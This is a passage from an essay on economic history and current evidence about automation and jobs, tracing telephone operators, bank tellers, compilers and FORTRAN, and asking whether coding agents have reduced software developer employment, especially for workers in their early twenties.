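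Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor's office, for example, might hire a stenographer to write up patients' notes. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as reinstatement. There was little productivity effect. AT&T usually raised its rates when it installed dial equipment, so the new jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls. Reinstatement depended on a healthy local economy. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the changeover. Manufacturing cities, which offered women few office jobs, also adjusted badly.

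To find out what happened to the operators themselves, the two economists had to follow women whose names changed when they married, which earlier researchers had been unable to do. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next using family trees that amateur genealogists had put on the website FamilySearch. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and compared operators in cities that had changed over with those in cities that had not.

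Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Only about a quarter of operators would have stayed in the job for ten years anyway, so the switch reduced the number who stayed by roughly a third. Women over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators of all ages who did work were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of operators from other cities, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved down the pay scale.

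A census taken every ten years misses what happens in between, but Feigenbaum and Gross cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities that recorded some of it. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries. The other 27, about a third, had done neither. Many of the operators had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

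The occupation also grew older. In 1920, 69 percent of the telephone industry's operators were aged 16 to 25, and by 1940 only 28 percent were. Long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed a person, and the companies wanted experienced operators to handle them. Experience therefore helped operators keep their jobs, but experienced operators who lost theirs were hurt more than young ones. The same could happen to developers if AI agents take over the simpler work first.

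National totals hid most of the effect of mechanical switching on telephone operators for a decade. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was still expanding, and then fell to 153,000 in 1940. AT&T did not finish the change to mechanical switching until 1978. The national change took nearly sixty years, but each local switchover took only a few minutes, and the local switchover was what mattered to the women who worked there.

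### Bank tellers

People who doubt that AI will cost jobs often cite bank tellers, because cash machines seemed certain to replace them and for a long time didn't. David Autor (2015) reports in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although they became a smaller share of all workers. Cash machines went from rare to common over the same period.

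*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains this by the cost of running a branch. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. At those rates, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have become 143 branches with about 1,860 tellers in 2004, so the new branches replaced about four in five of the jobs lost at the old ones. Tellers also spent less time counting out cash and more time selling loans and accounts.

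Autor points out that lawmakers were loosening the rules on where banks could open branches as cash machines spread, so the machines may not explain those extra branches. If banks would have expanded anyway, cash machines did destroy teller jobs, and the new rules happened to create others that hid the loss. Both explanations fit the same number of tellers, but they have opposite implications for developers. On Bessen's account, cheaper production itself created the demand, whereas on the other, tellers benefited from an unrelated change in the law.

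Teller employment has since fallen, to about 350,000 by the early 2020s, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. One likely cause is banking by computer and phone. Cash machines took over one of the tasks that people did in a branch, while phones give customers less reason to visit at all, which reduces the need for the other tasks too. But the decline also followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which banks merged, cut costs and closed branches they had opened in the boom. Because these changes overlapped, the national totals can't separate their effects.

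Someone who became a bank teller at 25 in 1980 could have stayed until 55 without seeing the trade shrink, unlike someone who started in 2008. The first technology to reach an occupation may not harm it, but that is poor evidence of what the second will do.

### Losses across many occupations

Spinners, weavers and telephone operators are famous because their losses were dramatic, so they may be a poor guide to what usually happens. Two studies avoid this problem by covering many occupations.

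*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) compares the earnings from 1986 to 2013 of Swedish workers whose occupations later shrank with those of similar workers in other occupations. The main difficulty is that declining occupations may attract different people, but the Swedish records are detailed enough to adjust for this, including for differences in cognitive and other skills. People in the declining occupations lost, on average, no more than 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings over the period. Some earned less while employed, and some spent more time out of work or in retraining.

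Over 28 years, a loss of 2 to 5 percent amounts to about seven to seventeen months' pay, a good deal less than the weavers lost. But people who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost up to 8 to 11 percent, or two to three years' pay. The study covers people who already had jobs in these occupations, most of which declined slowly, in a country with generous support for the unemployed. It can't show what happens to people who never got into the occupation, or to workers in a trade that shrinks by half in five years.

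Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the wording of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation to measure how closely new technology related to each job. They then linked the results to the earnings records of individual American workers. They separated technologies that do a worker's tasks from technologies that help the worker do them.

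Earnings growth slowed for people already in the job after both labour-saving technology and technology that helps workers. Labour-saving technology reduced earnings and raised the risk of job loss for workers of all kinds. Technology that helps workers increased employment and total wages in the occupation, but earnings growth slowed for its older and highly paid workers. Kogan and colleagues favour the explanation that experienced workers are paid partly for knowing the old way of working, and a new tool makes that knowledge less valuable. Newcomers have less to lose and learn the new way from the start.

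High pay protected people in the Swedish study and exposed them in parts of the American one. These results are compatible because the lowest earners have the fewest alternatives when an occupation shrinks, while the highest earners in an occupation that grows around a new tool may find that others can now do work that only they could do before. A senior developer who has spent twenty years mastering one programming language could therefore lose income even if Bessen is right and companies go on hiring more developers.

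## Has programming itself been automated before?

Programming languages began as a way to automate developers' work. A computer follows only simple numerical instructions, such as adding the number in one storage location to the number in another. In the early 1950s people wrote nearly all of these instructions by hand. Since then one tool after another has taken over parts of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of American developers has meanwhile grown from almost none to millions.

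### What the first compilers took over

Grace Hopper (1978), in *Keynote Address*, recalled programming one of the first large computers for the US Navy in the 1940s. She and her colleagues reused each other's routines by copying them out of notebooks. Each routine referred to its own lines by number, starting from line 0. Someone who copied a sine routine into a larger program at line 300 had to change "go to line 5" to "go to line 305" and correct every other reference in the same way. People were bad at both copying and adding, and in some copies a B turned into a 13.

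Between October 1951 and May 1952 Hopper wrote a program, A-0, that did this work. The user listed the routines a calculation needed and the numbers they should work on. A-0 fetched each routine from a library on magnetic tape, corrected the references and joined the pieces into one program. She called it a compiler because it took routines out of a library and put them together. The word now means a program that translates code people write into instructions a machine can run.

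Most people then thought of programming as writing these instructions, so they called any system that did part of it "automatic programming". John Backus, who led the IBM team that created the FORTRAN language, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that some of these systems only let people write a short word in place of a numerical code. Enthusiasts claimed that their systems had almost human understanding, but most did clerical work and made the computer five or ten times slower. Experienced programmers concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Some also wanted to keep outsiders away. In *Programming in America* (1976), Backus compares them to a priesthood and cites a report that many professionals opposed even the use of ordinary decimal numbers.

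Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, distinguished three roles. An analyst defined the problem, a "programmer" adapted it to a particular computer and drew a detailed flow chart, and a "coder" turned the chart into instructions. She told a conference that compilers might one day replace the coder "or release him to become a programmer". But she said coding and correcting errors took only 15 percent of the time needed to prepare a problem. A compiler that removed all of that work would have let the same people prepare only about 18 percent more problems (1/0.85). She said that telling a computer to "write my payroll checks" and pushing a button was still science fiction.

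### FORTRAN and COBOL

FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let scientists and engineers write calculations in something close to ordinary algebra. The compiler worked out the order of the arithmetic, where to keep each intermediate result, and which numbers to hold in the three index registers the machine used to find items in a list. Some of this had been highly skilled work. The compiler's rearrangements often astonished Backus and his colleagues, who would not have thought of them themselves.

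The motive for FORTRAN was the cost of programmers. Backus recalled that a computer centre usually spent at least as much on its programming staff as on the computer, and that the staff's share would grow as computers got cheaper. In its proposal for the language, IBM (1954) predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half, and let more people use the computer with less training. IBM estimated that coding and debugging took more than three-quarters of the total time spent on a problem, while Hopper's figure was 15 percent of preparation time. The two figures measure different things, but estimates of how much time today's developers spend writing code vary almost as widely.

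FORTRAN did save a great deal of time and money. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, cites the records of a contract programming company where the cost of each working instruction fell by about three quarters. Programming often took a tenth of the time it had before, and one line of FORTRAN replaced about seven machine instructions. Backus was reporting on his own project, but customers who had doubted him adopted FORTRAN quickly. By the autumn of 1958 it produced more than half of the instructions for the 66 or so computers of the model it ran on. The prediction about debugging was wrong, and Backus later called his team "hopelessly optimistic" about it.

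The prediction that companies would need fewer specialists failed too. In 1967, ten years after FORTRAN appeared, the United States had 100,000 programmers and needed at least 50,000 more immediately, according to a widely quoted study that Ensmenger and Aspray cite in *Software as Labor Process*. Salaries rose fast, and firms in New York sent work to inmates of Sing Sing prison, promising them permanent jobs on release.

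FORTRAN was not the only cause of this demand. The Navy's wartime computer did three additions a second, and the commercial machine for which Hopper wrote A-0 did 3,000. Making full use of faster computers took many more programs, and more companies were buying them. Without compilers, the shortage might have been even worse, or companies might have bought fewer computers. We can't tell which from the number of jobs alone.

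COBOL, a business language that computer manufacturers and users specified in 1959, went further in trying to make programs readable. It allows lines such as "SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY". *COBOL Program Fundamentals* (1967), a training text, told students that good COBOL programs are easy to read even for people who don't program. In *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, Shneiderman thinks the designers expected managers to read programs, and says this didn't work well because the meaning of a program is at least as hard to grasp as its notation. For example, a manager can read the line about tax and still not know whether gross pay includes overtime.

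In Shneiderman's view, COBOL greatly helped business computing expand, which raised demand for programmers. Many managers had wanted the opposite, and Ensmenger and Aspray describe how eagerly they adopted tools that promised to end their dependence on developers. But programming jobs may have become worse even as their number grew. Ensmenger and Aspray also discuss the labour historian Philip Kraft, who argued in 1977 that managers were succeeding in breaking programming into routine pieces and that most developers now carried out other people's plans.

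### Databases, libraries, rented computers and websites

Before SQL, a language from the 1970s for getting information out of databases, a developer who wanted to find every customer who owed more than 100 dollars wrote a procedure that went through the records. In SQL, a person describes the records they want, and the database software works out how to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor list SQL with FORTRAN and COBOL as languages that people expected to open programming to everyone. Some office workers learned SQL, but it mostly became another skill for developers.

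In the 1980s companies bought tools that generated code from diagrams, and "fourth-generation" languages that produced forms and reports from short descriptions. These removed much repetitive typing. But drawing a diagram precise enough to generate a whole program takes about as much thought as writing the program. Most diagram tools fell out of use in the 1990s, while the number of developers kept rising.

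The later tools let developers use work that other people had already done. Few developers now write their own code to encrypt a password or draw a chart, because they can use open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone may use for free. Cloud services rent out computers over the internet, so a small company no longer has to buy and install its own. Services such as Stripe handle card payments, which used to be a large project for each online shop. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly estimates that thousands of people write the popular libraries and frameworks, while tens of millions use them to build websites and apps. He also thinks cloud services increased the demand for developers, because companies began to run software continuously and needed people to keep improving it.

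WordPress and similar tools let people build a website without writing code. They took over the simple sites that small businesses and charities might otherwise have paid someone to make. Meanwhile, successful sites became so complicated that web developers split into those who build what visitors see and those who build the systems behind it.

O'Reilly concludes that each such tool led to more developers. But, as with cash machines and bank tellers, we can't tell from the total number of developers whether the tool or something else created the jobs. The record does show that none of these tools reduced demand for developers enough to outweigh everything else happening in software.

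### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) explained why better tools might bring smaller and smaller gains. He separated the essential tasks of working out a program's complex conceptual structure from the accidental tasks of expressing that structure in a programming language and fitting it to the machine's speed and memory. In a payroll program, deciding how overtime, a public holiday and a mid-month pay rise should combine is essential, and would be just as hard if the computer understood English perfectly. Remembering which storage location holds the tax rate is accidental, and compilers removed the need to do it.

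Brooks argued that most of the big gains had come from removing accidental difficulty, and predicted that no single development would make developers ten times as productive within a decade. Removing accidental work can produce a tenfold gain only if it takes up at least nine-tenths of the effort. If it takes up half, removing all of it only doubles output.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to coding agents. They think agents will also fall short of a tenfold gain because AI reduces only accidental difficulty. But they say AI has greatly compressed the writing stage, in which they include design, and Brooks counted designing the structure of a program as essential work. By his definition, agents already do some essential work. If a developer asks for a system to book meeting rooms, the agent decides what information a booking contains and what happens when two people want the same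 room. In Anthropic's records of its own agent, people left most such decisions about how to do the work to the agent.

Brooks's limit applies only to tools that leave the essential work alone. If half the effort is essential, as before, an agent that did all the accidental work and four-fifths of the essential work would leave a tenth of the original effort, which is the tenfold gain that Brooks ruled out. Nobody has measured a gain near that size in finished software across the trade, partly because of the bottlenecks in checking and delivery. The part of the essential work that agents can't do alone is finding out what the customer wants when nobody has written it down. An agent can ask or guess, but someone who knows the business has to say whether the answer is right, and that person may not be a developer.

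### Programmers and software developers in the official figures

The work that compilers first took over still has a descendant in American statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who mostly write and test code from specifications that other people have drawn up, separately from "software developers", who also design the software. Its survey of employers gives roughly these numbers of jobs:

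| Occupation | 2000 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 531,000 | 133,000 | −75% |
| Software developers | 639,000 | 1,535,000 | +140% |
| Both | 1,170,000 | 1,668,000 | +43% |

Programmers' share of the combined total fell from 45 percent to 8 percent. The Bureau doesn't design this survey for comparisons over time, and in 2000 it called the second group "software engineers", but the drop is far too large for either fact to explain.

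Some of the shift from programmers to software developers is relabelling. Bessen describes "computer programmer" as a job title that has been in decline for decades, and an employer who gives a programmer a more fashionable title may then report them as a developer. Titles have changed before. Hopper recalled that in the 1940s she and her colleagues were all "coders" and that the word "programmer" had not yet reached them from England. Some of the shift also reflects a real widening of jobs, as people who used to receive a specification began to help write it. In 2022 the typical programmer earned about 98,000 dollars and the typical software developer about 127,000, which suggests that the two occupations do differ. But the same gap would appear if employers had simply given the better title to their better-paid staff.

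Displacement accounts for the rest, but the survey can't measure it because it counts jobs and doesn't follow people. Two calculations set rough limits. Even if all 398,000 lost programmer jobs had turned into developer jobs, about 498,000 further developer jobs would have appeared, so the trade as a whole grew. And if 5 percent of programmers had left each year without being replaced, only about 172,000 of the 531,000 would have remained in 2022 (531,000 × 0.95^22). Ordinary departures could therefore explain about nine-tenths of the decline without any dismissals. Many programmers did lose their jobs, especially after the technology crash of 2000 to 2002, and companies also moved some of the work to countries with lower wages. Still, the figures fit what one would expect if the occupation shrank mainly because people stopped entering it and newcomers took broader developer jobs instead.

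### Who writes the exact program?

This history supports the view that AI is one more step in a long process. People have said for seventy years that the latest tool would let ordinary people program and free companies from expensive specialists. Earlier tools also brought substantial gains. FORTRAN's seven instructions per line are close to the eightfold increase in code that Demirer and colleagues measured with interactive agents, and in both cases finished work increased less than code did. The number of developers still grew, because total software output rose faster than output per developer.

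The history is a weaker guide in one respect, because all of the earlier tools needed a person to state exactly what the computer should do, even if the statement got shorter. Hopper said in 1952 that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define. A compiler follows fixed rules, so a developer who finds a mistake can trace it to a line that somebody wrote. Each new tool also came with its own exact notation or settings, and the people who learned these became the next generation of developers. Much of the new work after each round of automation came from this need to be exact.

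A coding agent accepts an incomplete statement. Someone can now ask for a payroll program in a sentence not much longer than Hopper's and get one that runs. If the sentence doesn't mention overtime, the agent picks a rule, and the program prints cheques whether or not the rule is right. The program is still exact, but no person had to write it, so whoever checks the result now has to be exact.

Companies will still need developers to check AI-written programs if checking takes a developer's training. O'Reilly cites the observation of Addy Osmani, a Google manager, that people without that training could get an impressive demonstration from AI but got stuck on the last 30 percent of a complex program, because they couldn't find the errors or direct the AI to a fix. Osmani was describing earlier tools, and current agents run tests and correct many of their own errors. A payroll clerk who knows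 the overtime rules may be able to tell whether a program pays people correctly without reading its code, but is less likely to notice that it stores everyone's bank details where a stranger could read them.

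## What has AI done to developers' jobs so far?

The United States has more software developers than it had in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but fewer of them are in their early twenties. Economists mostly accept both facts. They disagree about how many developers there would have been without AI and whether AI caused the decline among young developers.

### Coders and their coworkers

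Counting developers before and after 2022 can't show what AI did to their jobs, because other things changed for their employers that year. Interest rates rose, and people who had spent the pandemic online went back to spending their money elsewhere. Crane and Soto, economists at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, address this problem in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026). They compare coders with the people who work alongside them.

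Crane and Soto define coders broadly, as people in the occupations where programming is rated most important by O*NET, a Labor Department database. About 5.8 million people, or 3.7 percent of American workers, had these jobs in late 2022. Software developers are the largest group, but the definition also includes web developers, database administrators, physicists and people who program machine tools. O*NET has no programming rating for software developers, and its list of their tasks suggests that they mostly plan. Crane and Soto gave them a high rating anyway, because developers who described their duties in a census survey often said they wrote code.

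Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year, and afterwards by about 1 percent. To find out how much of the slowdown was specific to coders, Crane and Soto calculated how many there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. For example, if 60 percent of coders work for software companies that increase their other staff by 5 percent in a year, and 40 percent work for banks that increase theirs by 1 percent, the number of coders would have to grow by 3.4 percent to keep pace (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1). If it grew by only 0.4 percent, something that did not affect the other staff reduced coders' growth by 3 points.

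Growth on this measure has been about 3.2 points a year lower since ChatGPT than before it, when coders were already losing ground to their coworkers by about 1 percent a year. A loss of 3 percent a year for three years would reduce 5.8 million jobs to 5.3 million (5.8 × 0.97³), which gives the estimate of roughly 500,000 missing jobs.

As a check, Crane and Soto ran the same calculation on the fifth of jobs where people use AI least, and in most versions found no clear change after 2022. The result for coders held when they excluded either the pandemic months or software developers. It was more sensitive to how they defined the group of coders. When they made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance, although nearly all were still negative.

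Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have been coders found other work, some of which may now involve coding. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by making things cheaper. A company that expects AI to do the work next year may stop hiring this year, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the tools already save that much labour.

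The timing also makes it harder to attribute the shortfall to AI. The gap between coders and their coworkers widened noticeably only in mid-2024. A formal test for sudden breaks finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, though Crane and Soto think the test is probably detecting the end of the pandemic. In 2024, most developers who used AI had autocomplete and chatbots, which were weaker than today's coding agents. If AI caused the shortfall, it did so largely through those tools or through employers' expectations of better ones.

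### The same method applied to tellers and typists

Crane and Soto tested their method on census data from 1980 to 2012, using occupations whose history economists already know. Bank tellers are the most useful case. Their number hardly changed, but there would have been far more of them if they had kept their share of the banking workforce, so the method finds a large loss where a simple count finds none. It also finds large losses for bookkeepers and for the telephone operators still working in 1980. It attributes most of the decline in sewing machine operators to the decline of the whole textile industry, which was losing business to imports, and the rises and falls in the number of petroleum engineers to changes in the oil industry.

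The teller result helps explain what the 3 points mean for coders. Crane and Soto compare tellers with other bank workers. If cash machines led banks to open more branches, they also created some of those other workers' jobs. The tellers' shortfall is then a fair measure of how far machines replaced them within a bank, but it overstates how many teller jobs the machines eliminated overall. Similarly, if AI makes programs cheaper and a software company hires more salespeople to sell them, coders could fall further behind their coworkers even if the company also hires more coders.

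Employment of data entry keyers rose at first, but from the 1990s it fell well behind that of their coworkers. Crane and Soto suggest that the internet, and companies moving the work abroad, may explain this. The method can detect a change in an occupation's employment, but not whether automation caused it. If American companies moved programming jobs to cheaper countries after 2022, that would have produced the same kind of gap for programmers.

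### More developers, and fewer than there might have been

Bessen counted 2.5 million American software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. This doesn't contradict Crane and Soto, because employment can reach a record even as its growth slows. If an occupation of 100 people that used to grow by 5 percent a year slows to 2 percent, it has a record 106 people after three years, but about ten fewer than if it had kept growing at 5 percent.

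The two counts also cover different people. Bessen's developers are fewer than half of Crane and Soto's coders. Growth of about 1 percent a year among all coders comes to something like 180,000 jobs over three years, less than half of what Bessen finds for developers alone. If both figures are right, the other coding occupations shrank by about 200,000. That fits the long decline of the occupation that official statistics call "computer programmer", although monthly surveys are too noisy to support an exact number. (Bessen's total is also well above the 1.5 million developers that the survey of employers found in 2022, probably because it comes from the survey of households, which includes the self-employed.)

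Computer scientist Daniel Lemire makes a similar point in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026). He reports that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000.

Bessen expects the number of developers to keep growing. It rose between 2003 and 2025 even as output per developer increased by 150 percent, and he doubts that a further 50 percent gain from AI would turn out differently. But the earlier gain took 22 years, or about 4 percent a year. A 50 percent gain in three years would be about 14 percent a year, and customers would have to find uses for cheaper software more than three times as fast. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to respond in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. So employment could fall for some years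 even in a trade that, by the elasticity rule, would eventually add jobs.

AI companies will not make up the difference. Crane and Soto put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and AI groups at other large companies, would be less than 2 percent of American coders.

### Workers in their early twenties

The clearest losses are among the youngest workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

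Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by about 19 percent relative to the others, compared with 15 percent by July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations rose by about 10 percent.

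Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not give a precise figure for developers in their text, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where they work, updates a chart of developers' employment by age every month. In July 2026 the lab reported large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth in all older groups. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites Stanford's *AI Index* for a drop of nearly 20 percent in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, and dates it from 2024. The first version of the payroll study, in August 2025, gave almost the same figure but measured it from late 2022, so the size of the drop is better established than its speed.

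Few of the people in these comparisons lost a job. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had moved into the next age group by June 2026. The 11 percent fall is therefore mostly due to fewer young people getting developer jobs now than in 2022.

The records of hiring and departures fit this. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose a job, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed work as elsewhere, so a wave of dismissals can't explain the gap. Hiring rates for highly exposed and other work diverged after 2022, but base salaries barely did. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of what the best-paid developers earn.

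Slower growth alone can cause much of this damage. Suppose 5 percent of the people in a trade leave each year. If the trade grows by 5 percent a year, it hires ten people for every hundred it employs, five to replace leavers and five to expand. If growth drops to 1 percent, it hires six, so hiring falls by 40 percent without anyone being dismissed. Beginners can only get in through hiring, so they bear most of the loss. The number of developers can therefore be at a record high, as in Bessen's figures, even when it is a bad time to graduate in computer science.

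It also weakens the usual explanation for the age gap, that AI does the simple work companies used to give juniors, because any cause that slowed growth would hurt beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognise this problem, but reply that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs so far that their numbers are falling, which they have not done with other workers, and that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

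Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that AI's effect on employment depends on how people in an occupation use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Employment of young workers has fallen most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. There is no such pattern where people mostly work with the AI, and employment of workers over 40 has grown faster there. The researchers suggest that AI is good at what textbooks and manuals contain, which is mainly what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

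### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Their own checks give several reasons for caution. In a set of slides, Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, compares young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using data to April 2026. (The gap is again 19 percent, but this is a narrower comparison than the one above.) He then allows for other differences between the two groups of jobs:

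| Difference allowed for | How much slower the most exposed jobs grew |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 19% |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17% |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 16% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 10% |
| All of these | 9% |

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by about half, from 19 to 9 percent. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as schooling missed in the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces exactly what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations, so the gap to explain is plausibly between 9 and 19 percent.

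Exposed jobs did much better than others early in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home. For young workers, the advantage of exposed jobs rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level around November 2022. The other 17 points are a new loss, which kept growing for more than three years after that.

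ADP's customers may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, where the margin of error included zero. This matters less for developers, because the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services, which employ most of them. The disagreement is mainly in education, health care and public administration. But the payroll sample follows a fixed set of mostly larger firms, so it misses anyone who went to a new start-up instead.

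The best test is to compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, but economists who have tried this disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises the main results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment in American firms that adopted AI fell sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged staff to use AI, where any effect of AI should be larger. This may be because Danish employees use AI whether or not their employer encourages it. Tucker, using US government records, found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT appeared, but some of that trend may have begun earlier.

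Lambert and Schindler found that remote work, rather than AI, accounts for the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. Beginners learn by sitting near people who know more, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need no teaching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, which leave out many people.

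### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

In 2022, developers faced three further shocks that affected most other exposed workers less or not at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers hardly changed when they removed computer occupations and technology firms from their sample. This is good evidence that the general pattern is not just a slump in the technology industry, but it is not evidence about developers, because the check excludes them.

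The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund companies that expect their profits years from now. AI-exposed occupations as a whole are less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction, and the young workers' gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rates affect software start-ups.

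The evidence for over-hiring is stronger. Employment at software publishers grew by 8.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 10.4 percent a year from early 2020 to late 2022, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that, by mid-2025, employment in the industries that use many coders matched the level predicted by its pre-pandemic growth. This suggests that the industry's slump was a return to trend. Over-hiring would explain why coders did worse than their coworkers only if companies had hired too many coders in particular. That is quite possible because software companies competed for engineers during the boom, and the method would then count the correction as a shock to coders.

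The third shock was a tax rule. Until 2022 American companies could immediately deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, from their profits. From 2022 a law passed in 2017 required them to spread the deduction over five years. Previously, a start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. The rule made developers more expensive but not salespeople, so comparing coders with their coworkers doesn't remove its effect.

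Crane and Soto respond that coders also fell behind by about 3 points a year in industries that employ few of them, where the tax rule should matter less. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the rule reduced research spending. Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States in July 2025, and the gap for young workers kept widening after that. The rule may well have eliminated some developer jobs in 2022 and 2023, but it gave companies no obvious reason to keep hiring 40-year-olds and stop hiring 23-year-olds.

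Together, the other causes explain the bust of 2022 and 2023 better than AI does. Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, after they controlled for as many other factors as they could, the decline for young workers exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024. They think the earlier declines were probably not due to AI. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job-search site Indeed, told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that AI had not caused the collapse in technology hiring but might be slowing the recovery.

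### Job adverts to late 2026

Job adverts respond faster than employment. Adverts for American software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, stayed low, and began to recover in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 they were 14 percent higher than a year earlier, and that more than 47 percent mentioned AI. Over a slightly longer period, adverts for other kinds of work fell.

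The recovery then seems to have stopped. The index in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) stood at 72 on 1 May 2026, where 100 is the level of February 2020. In October Tech Times UK put adverts at about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, which is almost the same. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses a different source covering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled while demand for product managers, who decide what software should do, was doing well. One good half-year for product managers is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if agents were making software cheaper to write and leaving the choice of what to write as the scarce skill.

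Software job adverts have increased for less senior developers too, although journalists often describe the recovery as one for senior developers only. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, found that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. In another report, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that senior roles made up about the same share of all software adverts in early 2026, at 69 percent, the highest of any field. Adverts for everyone else must therefore have grown by roughly 13 percent as well. The recovery left juniors with about the same small share of adverts as before, in a market that was still more than a quarter smaller than before the pandemic.

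AI has made job adverts a worse guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who had AI help writing their adverts posted more jobs that they were less serious about filling.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Most public discussion is about layoffs, which employers announce, rather than the people they never hire. CIO Dive noted that large technology companies were naming AI as a main reason for reorganising in 2025, when Amazon's cloud business, Intel and Microsoft laid off tens of thousands of people. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, cut its staff from more than 10,000 to under 6,000 and gave AI as the reason. Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so it was still about 50% larger than before the pandemic, and over-hiring could explain the layoff just as well.

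A chief executive who has hired too many people has good reason to blame layoffs on AI, since that makes the company look advanced to investors rather than mistaken. Employers have the opposite incentive when they write to the government. New York requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if automation contributed. For months afterward, no employer ticked it. That doesn't show that nobody in New York lost a job to AI, because an employer gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract attention from politicians and unions. AI's part in layoffs is probably smaller than companies announce and larger than they report to the state.

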